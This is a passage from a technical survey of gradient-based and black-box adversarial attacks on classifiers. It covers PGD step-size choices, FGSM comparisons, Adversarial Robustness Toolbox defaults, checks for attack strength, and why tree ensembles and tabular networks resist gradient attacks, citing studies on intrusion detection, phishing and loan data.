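| ε/√T | 0.32ε | 3.2ε | 0.10ε | 10ε |
| ε/4 | 0.25ε | 2.5ε | 0.25ε | 25ε |
| ε/20 | 0.05ε | 0.5ε | 0.05ε | 5ε |

On images, the step size is commonly set to a fixed fraction of ε. *Robust Feature Inference* (2023), which tests a defence for image classifiers, uses ε/4 for L∞ attacks and ε/5 for L2 attacks, following published benchmarks. It also includes a second convention, 2ε/40 for L∞ and 2ε/100 for L2. The L∞ step is then ε/20, so 40 steps add up to 2ε, the distance from one edge of the allowed range to the other. Ten steps of that size cover at most half of the budget. The defence outperformed the undefended models under both conventions, so the choice did not affect that study's conclusion.

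*Categorical Robustness Assessment for Machine Learning based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2026) also applies the ε/4 rule to tabular records of network traffic, with L∞ budgets from 0.05 upwards, and calls the step size adaptive. The step size grows with ε but, unlike Auto-PGD's, does not respond to the loss during the run. Four steps can move a feature from its original value to the edge of the budget, and eight can move it from one edge to the other. However, the steps are too coarse for precise adjustments, because α stays at ε/4 no matter how many are taken.

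The rule ε/√T comes from a random-walk argument. Suppose the sign of a feature's slope is as likely to be positive as negative at each step, independently of earlier steps. After T steps of size α, the feature's typical distance from its start is α√T, not αT. Setting α√T equal to ε gives α = ε/√T. The assumption is pessimistic because the gradient's direction carries over from one step to the next, at least for the features that matter most. When the signs hold steady, the steps are larger than necessary, so the attack loses some precision but can still reach the edge of the budget. The rule also shortens the steps as T grows, unlike a fixed step of ε/4.

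A different approach fixes the sum of the steps. Li, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *PGD-Imp*, divide ε unequally among the steps so that the step sizes add up to exactly ε. No projection is needed, because no pixel can leave the budget. They start from the original image and stop as soon as the rounded image fools the model. With a budget of 8 on the pixel scale of 0 to 255 and up to 100 steps against a standard ImageNet classifier, they compared five schedules. Every one fooled the model on all images, so the comparison turned on the L2 size of the change:

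| Schedule | L2 size of the change |
|---|---|
| Growing steps, linear | 0.89 |
| Growing steps, cosine | 0.90 |
| Equal steps | 0.96 |
| Shrinking steps, linear or cosine | 1.03 |

Growing steps do better because the attack usually stops after about a third of the run, while the steps are still small. This suits Li and colleagues' aim of making changes that nobody notices, but is less suitable for testing robustness. A feature reaches the edge of the budget only if all its steps go in the same direction, so the method searches the outer part of the budget poorly. Tests on an undefended classifier that fails on every image cannot show this weakness.

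Auto-PGD's halving schedule is meant to combine reach with precision, which none of the fixed rules achieves with few steps.

### A step-size experiment on security data

Rajhans and Khawarey (2026), in *Empirical Analysis of Adversarial Robustness and Explainability Drift in Cybersecurity Classifiers*, attacked small neural networks trained on two tables of security data. One table describes websites, some of them phishing sites. The other, UNSW-NB15, describes network connections, some of them malicious. With the step size held fixed as the budget grew, PGD was weaker than FGSM on both tables, the reverse of the usual order.

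Reviewers questioned the result, and in July 2026 the two researchers published a follow-up in which they varied the step size. They z-scored the features, ran PGD for ten steps and tested budgets up to ε = 0.30. Their measure, the robustness index, is the area under the curve of accuracy against ε, scaled so that it amounts to the average accuracy over all budgets from 0 to 0.30. A lower index means a stronger attack. The results for UNSW-NB15, with the total travel added, were:

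| Attack | Total travel | Robustness index |
|---|---|---|
| PGD, α = 0.005 | 0.05 | 0.776 |
| PGD, α = 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.761 |
| PGD, α = 0.02 | 0.20 | 0.724 |
| FGSM | ε, in one step | 0.713 |
| PGD, α = 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.679 |
| PGD, α = 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.674 |

PGD is weaker than FGSM at the three step sizes too small to reach 0.30 in ten steps, and stronger at the other two. The phishing table follows the same pattern. FGSM's index is 0.677, while PGD's is 0.819 at step sizes of 0.01 or less and 0.651 at step sizes of 0.05 or more.

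The researchers explain the effect differently, arguing that at a small budget such as 0.033, ten steps of 0.01 overshoot the edge, and projection then keeps clipping the record so that it never reaches the boundary FGSM jumps to. At ε = 0.30, they say, ten steps of 0.01 add up to the whole budget and PGD becomes strong again.

The published explanation is the wrong way round. PGD with ten steps of 0.01 is at no disadvantage at small budgets and falls behind FGSM at budgets above 0.10. At ε = 0.033, the first three steps move a feature by 0.03. The fourth would take it to 0.04, but projection brings it back to 0.033, the edge of the budget, where FGSM also puts it. At ε = 0.30, all ten steps together move the feature only 0.10, a third of the budget.

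A rough calculation supports the total-travel account. Suppose that accuracy on UNSW-NB15 falls linearly as features move further, and that PGD gains nothing from recomputing the gradient. A line fitted to the indices for FGSM and α = 0.005 then predicts 0.753 for α = 0.01 and 0.723 for α = 0.02, close to the measured values of 0.761 and 0.724. For α = 0.05, the line predicts the same index as FGSM, 0.713, because both attacks can reach every budget tested. The measured index is 0.679, and the difference of 0.034 is a fair estimate of how much recomputing the gradient lowers the index on this dataset once the steps are large enough to reach every budget.

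The largest steps weakened the attack surprisingly little. At ε = 0.033, a step of α = 0.10 is three times the budget, so PGD could only jump between corners, yet this step gave the lowest index. Interior peaks evidently matter little for this network at these budgets. The gap between 0.679 and 0.674 is too small to interpret because the ablation used one trained network per table.

Two other statements in the follow-up do not match its own numbers. It describes α = 0.01 as the conventional choice of the largest budget divided by the number of steps, but 0.30/10 is 0.03. It also calls α = 0.01 the weakest setting tested, although α = 0.005 was weaker on UNSW-NB15. It recommends setting α to ε/T separately for each budget, which would have avoided the original problem. As a general rule, this step size is a little small, because the T steps add up to exactly ε, leaving no room for a backward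 step or a random start.

### Whether tables are to blame

The follow-up concludes that the effect is specific to z-scored tables, where features share a uniform scale and small steps don't work. But total travel is the step size times the number of steps for any kind of data, and pixels also share a uniform scale. Mądry and colleagues' attack on MNIST used the same step size of 0.01 with a budget of 0.3, and it could reach the edge of that budget only because it took 40 steps.

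This mistake is easier to make with tables. Studies of colour photographs often use ε = 8/255, or about 0.031, and ten steps of 0.01 travel more than three times that far. On a z-scored table with a budget of 0.30, the same ten steps cover at most 0.1, but the problem is easy to miss because 0.3 standard deviations may seem modest. Image researchers can also copy agreed budgets and matching step sizes from benchmarks, whereas studies of tabular data tend to choose their own ε. If a study tests many values of ε with one fixed α, the attack cannot use the full budget at any ε above αT.

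On images, an attack with too few steps can overstate a network's robustness even when the steps together are long enough to reach the edge of the budget. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Margin-Drop Coordinates for Cross-Budget Robustness Evaluation*, attacked 42 pretrained image networks with PGD under an L2 budget. They used step sizes of ε/4 and ε/10, ran each from five starting points and kept the strongest result. ViT-B/16 still correctly classified 60.1% of the images it had originally got right after ten steps, but only 8.4% after 200. DINO ViT-S/16 lost only 2.0 percentage points from the same change, while 17 of the 42 networks lost at least 20.

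Ten steps of ε/4 travel 2.5ε, enough to cross the whole budget, so distance was not the obstacle for ViT-B/16. The attack needed more gradient evaluations to find an effective perturbation. Enough travel is therefore necessary but not sufficient for a strong attack, on images as much as on tables. The result after ten steps also did not predict which networks would collapse. The rank correlation between a network's accuracy at ten steps and its later loss of accuracy was −0.006, where 0 means no relationship.

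### Similar symptoms, other causes

An iterative attack doing worse than FGSM is a good reason to check the settings, but it does not prove that the step size is the cause. *Beyond the Efficiency-Efficacy Dilemma* (2026) reports a similar result for malware detection. With ε = 0.15, FGSM lowered accuracy from 0.882 to 0.471, while PGD lowered it only to 0.563. However, those attacks were computed on one model and tested on another. Repeated steps can overfit the perturbation to the first model, so PGD can do worse than FGSM on the second even with a well-chosen step size.

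Equal results for FGSM and PGD are ambiguous in another way. In *Adversarial Training for Tabular Credit Scoring* (2026), which uses peer-to-peer lending records, the two attacks on an ordinarily trained model produced the same scores to three decimal places. The number of loans the model put into each class differed by one, out of about 62,600. This happens when the signs of the slopes hardly change within the budget and PGD travels far enough to reach FGSM's corner. It would also happen if PGD took steps so long that it visited only corners and ended on the same one. In both cases PGD was able to travel far enough, because otherwise it would have been weaker than FGSM.

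In the same study, the models trained on adversarial examples were more accurate under attack than on unaltered loans. The model trained with FGSM had an accuracy of 0.846 on unaltered loans and 0.893 on loans altered by FGSM. For the model trained with PGD, accuracy rose from 0.840 to 0.887 under PGD. An attack that works as intended would not raise accuracy, so these figures cannot be used to estimate worst-case accuracy. The models may have learned to treat the perturbation itself as a clue to the right answer, a known risk when the attack uses the true class to compute its gradient during training.

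Attacks adapted to tables can also fail for reasons that have little to do with how far they can move a record. Simonetto and colleagues attribute the low success rate of constrained PGD, a version for tables with rules between features, to the difficulty of finding a record that is both valid and misclassified. Longer steps would not necessarily make such a record easier to find.

Testing several step sizes is the best protection against these ambiguities. *Probabilistic Robustness-driven Universal Adversarial Perturbations with Explainability* (2026) does this for an intrusion-detection system, comparing three ways to construct a universal perturbation, a single change meant to fool the model on many records. The original experiments used a step of ε at each of 30 iterations. The researchers then repeated them with steps of ε/5, ε/10 and ε/20 and with a step that shrinks during the run,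 and compared the methods, each at its own best setting. Even the smallest fixed step allows a total travel of 1.5ε, so none of the fixed settings was handicapped as PGD was on UNSW-NB15. This comparison is fairer than one with a single shared step size, which may suit one method and not another.

### Budgets when some features are fixed

An attacker who can change only some fields in a table needs a larger budget for the same effect, and the step size has to grow with it. Godfrey, Kvinge and colleagues (2023), in *How many dimensions are required to find an adversarial example?*, measured this on images by letting PGD change only a random subset of the input values. Under an L∞ budget, the success rate depended almost entirely on ε times the fraction of values PGD could change. Under an L2 budget, it depended on ε times the square root of that fraction.

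The L∞ result follows from FGSM's predicted gain, which is ε times the sum of the absolute slopes. Fixing a random half of the features removes about half of the sum, so ε has to roughly double to restore the gain. Under an L2 budget, the predicted gain is ε times the length of the gradient. Fixing half of the features shortens the gradient by a factor of about √2, so ε only has to rise by about 41%.

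Godfrey and colleagues found that success at a given ε dropped markedly only once the attack could change fewer than about 10% of the values. That threshold may not hold for tables, which have far fewer features than images and whose fixed features are not a random sample. A bank may verify the fields that influence its model most, and fixing those would weaken the attack more than their share of the features suggests. Scaling up ε to compensate for fixed features also has no effect if the steps are too small to reach the new limit. For example, if someone runs ten steps of α = 0.01, fixes half of the features and doubles ε from 0.10 to 0.20, the attack can still travel at most 0.10 in total.

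### eps and eps_step in the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox

Many studies of tabular and gene expression data run their attacks with the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox (ART), an open-source library that IBM started. Its FGSM, PGD and Auto-PGD attacks all take the parameters eps, which is the budget ε, and eps_step. The defaults are 0.3 for eps and 0.1 for eps_step in all three attacks, but eps_step does something different in each.

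The eps_step parameter has no effect on plain FGSM, which takes a single step of length eps. A paper that reports "FGSM with eps = 0.3 and eps_step = 0.01" therefore describes the same attack as one that reports eps = 0.3 and eps_step = 0.1. The parameter matters only if the user sets the option "minimal" to true. FGSM then computes the sign direction once, tries changes of eps_step, twice eps_step and so on up to eps, and keeps the first one that alters the prediction. A smaller eps_step makes this search finer, but the maximum change is still eps.

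In PGD, eps_step is the step size α. Its default of 0.1 over the default 100 iterations gives a total travel of 10, more than thirty times the default budget. Problems arise when users change one parameter and leave the others. With ten iterations and the default eps_step, the total travel is 1.0, which is too short if eps is set to 2 on z-scored data. With eps at 0.03, the default step is more than three times the budget, so PGD visits only the corners of the allowed region. The attack starts from the original input by default. Setting num_random_init to 1 or more turns on random starts, which require a total travel of 2ε.

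ART's Auto-PGD starts with a step of length eps_step, whereas the algorithm published by Croce and Hein starts with 2ε. With the default values, eps_step is a third of the budget and a sixth of the published first step. The attack can later halve its step size but never increase it. Momentum does not compensate for the shorter start, because it averages each step with the previous move, and the average cannot exceed the longer of the two.

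ART's version also starts every run from a random point. If a user sets eps to 0.3, eps_step to 0.01 and the number of iterations to 10, the attack can move at most 0.10 in total, but it may need to move up to 0.60. It is then limited in the same way as PGD in the UNSW-NB15 experiment, although users may expect from its name that there is no step size to choose. Setting eps_step to twice eps restores the published first step.

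### Checking that an attack has used its budget

The following checks need little more than a few extra runs on a sample of records.

1. Compute αT/ε for every budget in the test. The ratio should be at least 1 from the original record and at least 2 from a random start, with some room for backward steps. For an adaptive attack, add up the step sizes it actually used.

2. Run FGSM on the same model and records with the same ε. If PGD leaves a higher robust accuracy, its settings are the first suspect. Huang and colleagues include the one-step result among the candidates from which they pick the strongest, so their iterative attack can never score worse than a single step.

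3. Measure how far the features moved in the useful direction. Multiply each change by the sign of that feature's slope at the original record, and average over the features that the attack may alter. An average close to ε means that the attack reached a corner. A much lower one can mean an interior peak or too little travel. Doubling α helps to tell them apart, because robust accuracy will drop if travel was the problem.

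4. Record the loss after each step and keep the best point. A loss that is still rising at the end calls for more steps, and one that jumps up and down calls for shorter ones. Durgule (2026), in *Geometry Is Not Robustness*, used 20 steps of ε/4 on small pictures of clothing and found that the loss levelled off before the last step. The loss curves of the adversarially trained models looked much alike even though their robust accuracies differed substantially, so a flat curve is evidence that the attack has settled and says little about how robust the model is.

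5. Repeat the attack with several times as many steps and with at least three step sizes, such as ε/10, ε/4 and ε, and report the lowest robust accuracy. Where time is short, give the extra steps to the models on which PGD already gained most over a single step. Among the 42 image networks, the size of that gain after ten steps had a rank correlation of 0.81 with the accuracy lost at 200.

6. Raise ε well beyond the range of interest. Robust accuracy should keep falling towards zero. If the curve flattens at ε = αT, the attack has run out of travel. Carry out this check on the records that the model finally receives, since clipping to a permitted range or rounding to whole numbers can undo small changes after the attack has finished.

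## What image classifiers offer a gradient attack

The usual explanation for why gradient attacks work on images has three parts. An image has thousands of inputs, so changes too small to see can add up to a large change in the classifier's score. Its pixels have a spatial arrangement, which convolutional networks exploit. These networks are also smooth enough for the gradient to point towards a higher loss. A 20-column table classified by decision trees has none of these properties. The evidence is strong for the role of the gradient, mixed for the number of inputs and thin for the spatial arrangement.

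### Small changes that add up

Suppose a linear model has n inputs with equal weights whose squares add up to 1. Each weight is then 1/√n, so a sign step of size ε shifts the score by n × ε/√n = ε√n. A CIFAR-10 photograph has 32 × 32 pixels in three colours, or 3,072 inputs, so an ε of 8/255 shifts the score by 1.74. With 20 inputs, the same ε shifts it by 0.14, and the attacker would need an ε of 0.39 to match the photograph.

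The gradient's advantage over random noise also grows with the number of inputs. Random noise that moves every input up or down by ε typically shifts the score by about ε, however many inputs there are. Following the gradient therefore shifts the score about 55 times as far as random noise does on the photograph, and about 4.5 times as far on the 20-column table.

Goodfellow and colleagues argued in 2014 that the shift grows in proportion to the number of inputs, assuming the average weight stays the same size. Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues corrected this in *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension* (2018). Standard practice is to start a neuron with smaller weights when it has more inputs, so that signals keep a similar strength from layer to layer. With d inputs, the typical weight is proportional to 1/√d, so the shift grows with √d instead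 of d. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues proved this for untrained networks with a common type of neuron, whether the layers are convolutional or fully connected.

Training changes the weights, so they also tested trained networks. They enlarged CIFAR-10 images from 32 pixels per side to 64, 128 and 256 by copying adjacent pixels, and trained networks of similar structure and equal parameter count at each size. The enlarged images contain no new information, and the networks were about equally accurate at every size. But the L1 norm of the gradient, which determines the gain from a small sign step, grew with √d. Going from 32 to 256 pixels per side multiplies d by 64, so the predicted growth is eightfold. Training on PGD examples weakened the effect, and a large enough training budget eliminated it.

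### Why the number of inputs is not enough

A larger shift in the score may not change the prediction if the score also starts further from the decision boundary. Tanay and Griffin (2016), in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, make this objection to the original argument. Suppose the two classes in the equal-weights model differ by 0.2 on every input. Their average scores are then 11.1 apart with 3,072 inputs and 0.89 apart with 20. An attack with ε = 8/255 covers 16% of the distance between the averages in both cases, so the extra inputs give the attacker no advantage.

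Tanay and Griffin tested this with linear support vector machines that separate handwritten 3s from 7s. They enlarged the digits from 28 × 28 to 200 × 200 pixels, which multiplied the number of inputs by 51. The L2 change needed to make the model misclassify 99% of the test digits rose from 4.6 to 31, but the average change per pixel was 0.16 for the small digits and 0.155 for the large ones. The error rate on unaltered digits was 2.7% at both sizes.

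A small example shows how the two enlargement experiments can produce results that seem to conflict. Suppose a model gives one feature a weight of 2, and someone adds an exact copy of that column to the table. Weights of 1 and 1 on the two columns produce the same scores as before, and so do weights of 4 and −2, because the columns always agree in real data. A sign step of 0.1 shifts the score by 0.2 in the first model and by 0.6 in the second, because the attack can move the two copies in opposite directions. Both models fit ordinary training data equally well, but regularisation, a penalty on large weights during training, favours the first.

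Tanay and Griffin used a regularised linear model, whereas the networks of Simon-Gabriel and colleagues started with random weights, which differ between copies of the same pixel. This probably explains why enlarging the images hurt only the networks. It also fits the finding that strong PGD training removes the effect, since Simon-Gabriel and colleagues say such training acts as if it first shrank the images to their original size. Extra inputs make a model easier to attack when they allow weights that the data do not constrain.

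Tanay and Griffin also constructed a case with 10,000 inputs and no adversarial examples. The left half of each image is random noise, and the right half is black in one class and white in the other. A linear model learns to ignore the left half and weight the right half evenly. Following the gradient to the decision boundary turns the right half grey, which a person would also see as halfway between the classes.

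A model with few inputs can also be easy to fool. Godfrey and colleagues show that, for a linear model, the smallest L∞ change that brings the score s to the boundary is exactly |s| divided by the sum of the absolute weights. For the three-feature loan model, that is 0.4/6, or 0.067, only about twice the usual budget for colour photographs.

A small number of features does not necessarily protect a model trained on real tables. In *On the Robustness of Tabular Foundation Models*, Djilani, Simonetto and colleagues (2025) attacked a neural network called RLN with CAPGD, Simonetto and colleagues' adaptation of Auto-PGD to tables. On LCLD, a table of loan applications with 28 features, the attack cut accuracy on the class of interest from 68.1% to 0.2%. On WIDS, a table of intensive-care patients with 186 features, the same attack with the same budget cut it only from 77.5% to 62.1%. The tables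 differ in too many other ways to isolate the effect of the number of features.

It is also unclear how much of the problem a linear argument can explain. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* cites earlier work in which some adversarial examples violated the classifier's local linearity and less linear classifiers were not more robust. However, Simon-Gabriel and colleagues found that gradient size predicted vulnerability almost perfectly across the CIFAR-10 networks they trained, though at a budget of only 0.5% of the pixel range. The linear account is therefore most reliable for small changes, but studies of tabular data often use much larger ones.

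The advantage of having many inputs also depends on the norm. Under an L2 budget, the attack shifts the score of the equal-weights model by exactly ε, whether there are 20 inputs or 3,072. More inputs help only if the budget grows with √n, as it does when the researcher holds the average change per pixel constant. An L2 budget of 0.5 allows an average change of about 0.009 per input on the photograph and 0.11 on the 20-column table. Part of the apparent difference between images and tables therefore comes from how researchers set ε.

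### Neighbouring pixels and shared filters

Neighbouring pixels usually have similar values, and an object is still the same object when it moves a few pixels. Convolutional networks are built around both facts. A convolution slides a small filter, often 3 × 3 pixels, across the image and uses the same weights at every position.

Gradient attacks do not need this arrangement, because FGSM, PGD and Auto-PGD treat the input as a plain list of numbers. If someone shuffles the pixels of every image in the same way and rearranges the network's connections to match, the predictions stay the same and the attacks produce the same changes in shuffled order. The attacks do not need shared filters either, since the √d growth that Simon-Gabriel and colleagues proved also holds for fully connected networks.

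Spatial structure may still help an attack in two indirect ways. Shared filters could make it more efficient, because a faint pattern that misleads a filter in one corner of an image may also mislead it everywhere else. Redundant pixels also allow changes that never occur in real photographs but that nobody notices. Correlated columns in a table allow unrealistic changes too, as in the copied-column example, but two columns that record the same debt must match, whereas neighbouring pixels can differ by 0.03 without anyone noticing.

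The columns of a table have no natural order. A model must know which value is an income and which is a debt, but moving the income column should not affect the prediction. In *A Mechanistic Study of Tabular Foundation Models*, Biloš, Wilson and colleagues (2026) tested this on large pretrained models for tables. Reordering the columns changed accuracy on a dataset by up to 8 percentage points. The exception was Mitra, a model designed to ignore column order, whose average predicted probabilities moved by at most 0.3 percentage points.

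Most of this sensitivity to order is not useful. When Biloš and colleagues removed the parts of two other models that encode position, the models' predictions became exactly independent of certain reorderings, and accuracy on the researchers' benchmark was essentially unchanged. But when they removed every mechanism that let the model TabICLv2 tell columns apart, its accuracy fell by 50 points on an artificial dataset whose 12 columns all had the same distribution of values.

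An attack on an order-sensitive model may therefore exploit the arbitrary order of the columns. One way to check is to reorder the columns in the same way in both the adversarial record and the labelled data the model uses, then see whether the model still makes the wrong prediction.

### Folding a feature vector into an image

Some researchers reshape a feature vector into a square so that an image network can process it, as in some studies of gene expression. This gives the data the shape of an image but not its spatial structure. The network applies the same filter to each group of neighbouring values, even though the order of the features may be arbitrary.

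The gradient remains exact because folding a record into a square only rearranges its numbers. A gradient attack therefore still works in principle, but empty cells can distort the measured success rate. Twenty features in a 5 × 5 square leave five cells that correspond to no feature. Unless the attacker fixes these cells, the attack will change them too, and it may succeed only because of them. Those changes disappear when the attacker converts the square back into a record, and the original prediction may return. Under an L2 budget, changes to the empty cells also use up part of the permitted perturbation. Evaluators should keep these cells at their original values and measure success on the recovered record.

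Square Attack depends more directly on the layout. Its patches cover whichever features happen to be adjacent in the folded vector, so folding the vector differently could change the result.

Missing spatial structure may by itself make tables harder to attack, but this remains a conjecture. One could test it directly by training the same kinds of network on ordinary images and on images with shuffled pixels, then comparing robust accuracy at the same ε. Comparing photographs with loan applications cannot settle the question, because the number of inputs, the scaling and the model usually differ too.

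### Decision trees and the missing gradient

A decision tree applies a series of threshold tests, such as whether debt exceeds 24,000 euros, until it reaches a leaf that holds its output. Random forests average the outputs of many trees, and XGBoost adds them up. If a change to the record crosses no threshold, the record stays in the same leaf of every tree and the output does not change. The model is piecewise constant, with a slope of zero except at the thresholds, where the output jumps and no slope exists.

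*SHIELD-IDS* (2026), a proposed defence for network intrusion detection, adds XGBoost and a similar method, LightGBM, to a group of classifiers partly because gradient directions are largely uninformative for trees. This is correct, but it only protects the system against attackers who rely on gradients. According to *Symmetry Defense Against XGBoost Adversarial Perturbation Attacks* (2023), attackers can get around the problem by estimating a gradient from the model's outputs or by searching the structure of the trees.

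ZOO, a black-box attack, takes the first approach. It estimates the slope by increasing one feature slightly and dividing the change in loss by the size of the increase. For the applicant who owes 25,000 euros when the tree's limit is 24,000, changing the debt by 50 euros does not affect the decision. The estimated slope is therefore zero, even though reducing the debt by 1,000 euros would get the loan approved.

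In July 2026, Rajhans and Khawarey, in *Beyond Gradient-Based Attacks*, the follow-up that also contains the step-size experiment, measured the consequences on four tables of security data. They compared ZOO with Square Attack and with HopSkipJump, which uses only the predicted label. The figures below are again robustness indices (average accuracy over all budgets up to 0.30):

| Table (number of features) | Model | Accuracy before attack | ZOO | Square Attack | HopSkipJump |
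|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing (48) | XGBoost | 0.981 | 0.980 | 0.362 | 0.653 |
| Phishing (48) | Random forest | 0.977 | 0.915 | 0.793 | 0.805 |
| UNSW-NB15 (43) | XGBoost | 0.974 | 0.886 | 0.299 | 0.806 |
| UNSW-NB15 (43) | Random forest | 0.964 | 0.806 | 0.184 | 0.844 |
| NF-ToN-IoT (10) | XGBoost | 0.998 | 0.973 | 0.460 | 0.516 |
| NF-ToN-IoT (10) | Random forest | 0.998 | 0.679 | 0.482 | 0.517 |
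| HIKARI-2021 (83) | XGBoost | 0.999 | 0.997 | 0.438 | 0.894 |
| HIKARI-2021 (83) | Random forest | 0.998 | 0.654 | 0.492 | 0.619 |

On the Phishing table, XGBoost looks almost perfectly robust under ZOO, but Square Attack lowers the index to 0.362. Square Attack used 150 queries per record at each budget, while ZOO used 980. Across five repetitions with different random seeds, the average gap between the two attacks on XGBoost was between 0.53 and 0.58 on every table. On the ten-feature table, the small number of inputs gave XGBoost little protection.

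Rajhans and Khawarey then gave ZOO more queries. On the Phishing table, probing all the features instead of 12% of them left the index for XGBoost at 0.970. In a separate test on fewer records, raising the number of steps from 20 to 200 left it at 0.920. On UNSW-NB15, probing more features lowered the index from 0.964 to 0.852, still far above the 0.299 under Square Attack.

They conclude that the failure is intrinsic to the piecewise-constant surface, which is a little too strong because both tests varied the number of probes but not their length. In the loan example, repeating the 50-euro probe never helps, but a single probe that lowers the debt by 1,500 euros crosses the threshold. Longer probes might therefore partly fix ZOO, although they would measure jumps in the output instead of estimating a slope.

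ZOO did better against random forests, which Rajhans and Khawarey attribute to smoother boundaries. A random forest is also piecewise constant, but its steps can be smaller and more numerous. On Phishing and UNSW-NB15, both the forests and the XGBoost models had 200 trees, but the forests' trees had up to 12 levels and XGBoost's had up to 6. A tree with 12 levels can contain 4,095 thresholds and one with 6 levels only 63, so a short probe is more likely to cross a threshold in the forest. Tree depth may therefore explain the difference just as well as model type does.

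Testing a defence only with ZOO can make it appear to reduce robustness, even when it improves robustness to another attack. When Rajhans and Khawarey retrained XGBoost on Phishing data that included records altered by Square Attack, its index rose from 0.372 to 0.755 under Square Attack but fell from 0.977 to 0.928 under ZOO.

### Searching the leaves

An attacker who can see a tree ensemble's splits and leaf values does not need a gradient. *An Efficient Adversarial Attack for Tree Ensembles* (Zhang, Zhang and Hsieh, 2020) replaces the continuous search with a search over combinations of leaves. Every record falls into one leaf of each tree, and records that share the same combination of leaves get the same output. Each combination covers a box in the space of possible records, and the attack can directly compute the point in that box nearest to the original record.

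The attack starts from any misclassified record and looks at combinations that differ from the current one in a single tree. It moves to the misclassified combination closest to the original record, and repeats this until none is closer than the current one. These moves can cross large flat regions where a gradient attack would have no gradient to follow.

Zhang and colleagues tested the method on MNIST with 200 trees for each of the ten digits. They compared the size of the L∞ change with the smallest possible one, which an exact but slow optimisation method can find:

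| Method | Size of change relative to the smallest possible | Seconds per image |
|---|---|---|
| Exact optimisation | 1 | 375 |
| Leaf search | 2.07 | 0.24 |
| Cube, a random search | 4 | 4.42 |
| HopSkipJump | 8.36 | 1.8 |
| SignOPT, which uses only predicted labels | 13.93 | 3.7 |

A simpler version that changed one feature at a time often got stuck, because thresholds on several features can enclose a leaf. On MNIST, its average L2 change was 0.229, compared with 0.108 for the leaf search. This suggests that ZOO, which also probes features one at a time, can miss a leaf that the record reaches only if two features change together.

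Whether FGSM has a gradient to use depends on the model rather than the type of data. A decision tree lacks one whether it classifies MNIST digits or loans, while a neural network that classifies loans has one. Tables seem harder for gradient attacks partly because people so often use trees on them.

### Borrowing a gradient from a neural network

PGD can also attack tree-based models indirectly. In *Attacking Tabular Foundation Models*, Nassiri, Challa and colleagues (2026) trained a small neural network to imitate the probabilities that XGBoost assigned to network traffic, ran a version of PGD on the imitation and submitted the altered records to XGBoost. Because the attack must transfer from the imitation to XGBoost, the result depends on the quality of the imitation as well as the attack. The imitations agreed with the models they copied on about 98–99% of unaltered records.

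Nassiri and colleagues also added random noise with the same ε to each record, to separate the effect of the gradient from the model's sensitivity to any change. On CIC-IDS2017, a table of network connections with 75 features, the share of records whose XGBoost prediction changed was up to 38.5 percentage points higher under the attack than under noise. On N-BaIoT, which has 114 features and describes traffic from connected devices, the largest difference was 52.0 points, at an ε of only 0.10 standard deviations. The attack could change every feature freely, so not all of the altered records describe possible traffic, but the results show that a gradient from another model can be informative about a tree-based model.

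How well this works depends on the data. Djilani and colleagues took adversarial records made for eight other models and submitted them to XGBoost. On the loan table, records made for VIME, a neural network, lowered XGBoost's accuracy from 67.9% to 10.2%, about the same as the 10.3% from attacking XGBoost directly. On URL, a table of web addresses, the most effective records made for another model lowered its accuracy from 97.4% to 46.6%, while a direct attack lowered it to 16.3%.

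### Gates and attention in tabular networks

Neural networks designed for tables have gradients, but these are not always as useful as those of image networks. STG learns a gate for each feature, which lets the feature through or blocks it. TabNet selects features in several stages using attention, which weights some parts of the input more heavily than others. TabTransformer uses attention to combine information from categorical columns.

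Djilani and colleagues attacked all three with CAPGD and with a stronger attack called CAA, which first runs CAPGD and then applies an evolutionary search to the records that CAPGD failed to change. The search does not use gradients, so a large gap between the two results means that the model had weaknesses that the gradient attack missed. These are the accuracies on the class of interest, in per cent:

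| Model | Loans, unaltered | Loans, CAPGD | Loans, CAA | URL, unaltered | URL, CAPGD | URL, CAA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| STG | 66.0 | 56.1 | 52.6 | 93.3 | 71.5 | 56.9 |
| TabNet | 67.5 | 7.3 | 0.3 | 93.4 | 17.9 | 9.1 |
| TabTransformer | 70.2 | 36.9 | 5.6 | 93.6 | 9.4 | 8.3 |
| TabPFNv2 | 59.7 | 22.4 | 9.0 | 97.1 | 47.6 | 25.2 |
| TabICL | 59.6 | 18.5 | 10.2 | 96.7 | 82.9 | 20.2 |

STG was more robust than TabNet and TabTransformer under both attacks. If misleading gradients were the only reason, the search should have found many more adversarial records, but it lowered accuracy on the loan table by only another 3.5 points. STG may be more robust because its closed gates leave the attacker fewer features that affect the prediction. Selecting features doesn't guarantee robustness, though, since TabNet also selects them and was among the easiest models to fool.

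On TabTransformer, the gradient attack missed many more adversarial examples, but only on the loan data. There, CAPGD left accuracy at 36.9% and the search reduced it to 5.6%, while on URL the search barely reduced accuracy further. So attention alone does not make gradients uninformative. The difference between the tables may be partly due to their different rules for what counts as a valid record.

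### Tabular foundation models

TabPFNv2 and TabICL, in the last two rows of the table, are tabular foundation models, pretrained on large numbers of artificial tables. To use one, a bank supplies the new loan application and a context of several thousand past loans with known outcomes. The model predicts the new loan's outcome in a single pass, without adjusting its weights. Because the model is a neural network, a white-box attacker can hold the context fixed and compute the gradient with respect to the new application.

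TabICL on the URL table is the clearest case of a gradient attack overstating a neural network's robustness. The model kept 82.9% accuracy under CAPGD but only 20.2% under CAA. Even the lower figure may be too high, because the robust accuracy of both foundation models on this table more than halved when Djilani and colleagues raised the number of search iterations from 50 to 200. Raising the number of CAPGD iterations from 5 to 20 made little difference to CAA, but they did not report the effect on CAPGD alone, so a longer gradient attack might have closed some of the gap.

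The cause of the gap remains unknown. Concentrated attention may contribute, but there is weak evidence that it isn't the main obstacle. Biloš and colleagues found that TabPFNv2 behaves much like a weighted vote among the rows of its context, and that at the decisive layer the most heavily weighted row receives 92.5% of the attention on average. A vote this concentrated could stay almost constant under small changes and then jump when another row takes over, much as a tree's output does. TabICLv2 compares the new record with an average for each class and shows no such concentration. If concentrated attention were the main obstacle, TabPFNv2 should have resisted the gradient attack on URL better than TabICL did, but TabICL resisted it better. This evidence is weak because the two studies used different versions of TabICL.

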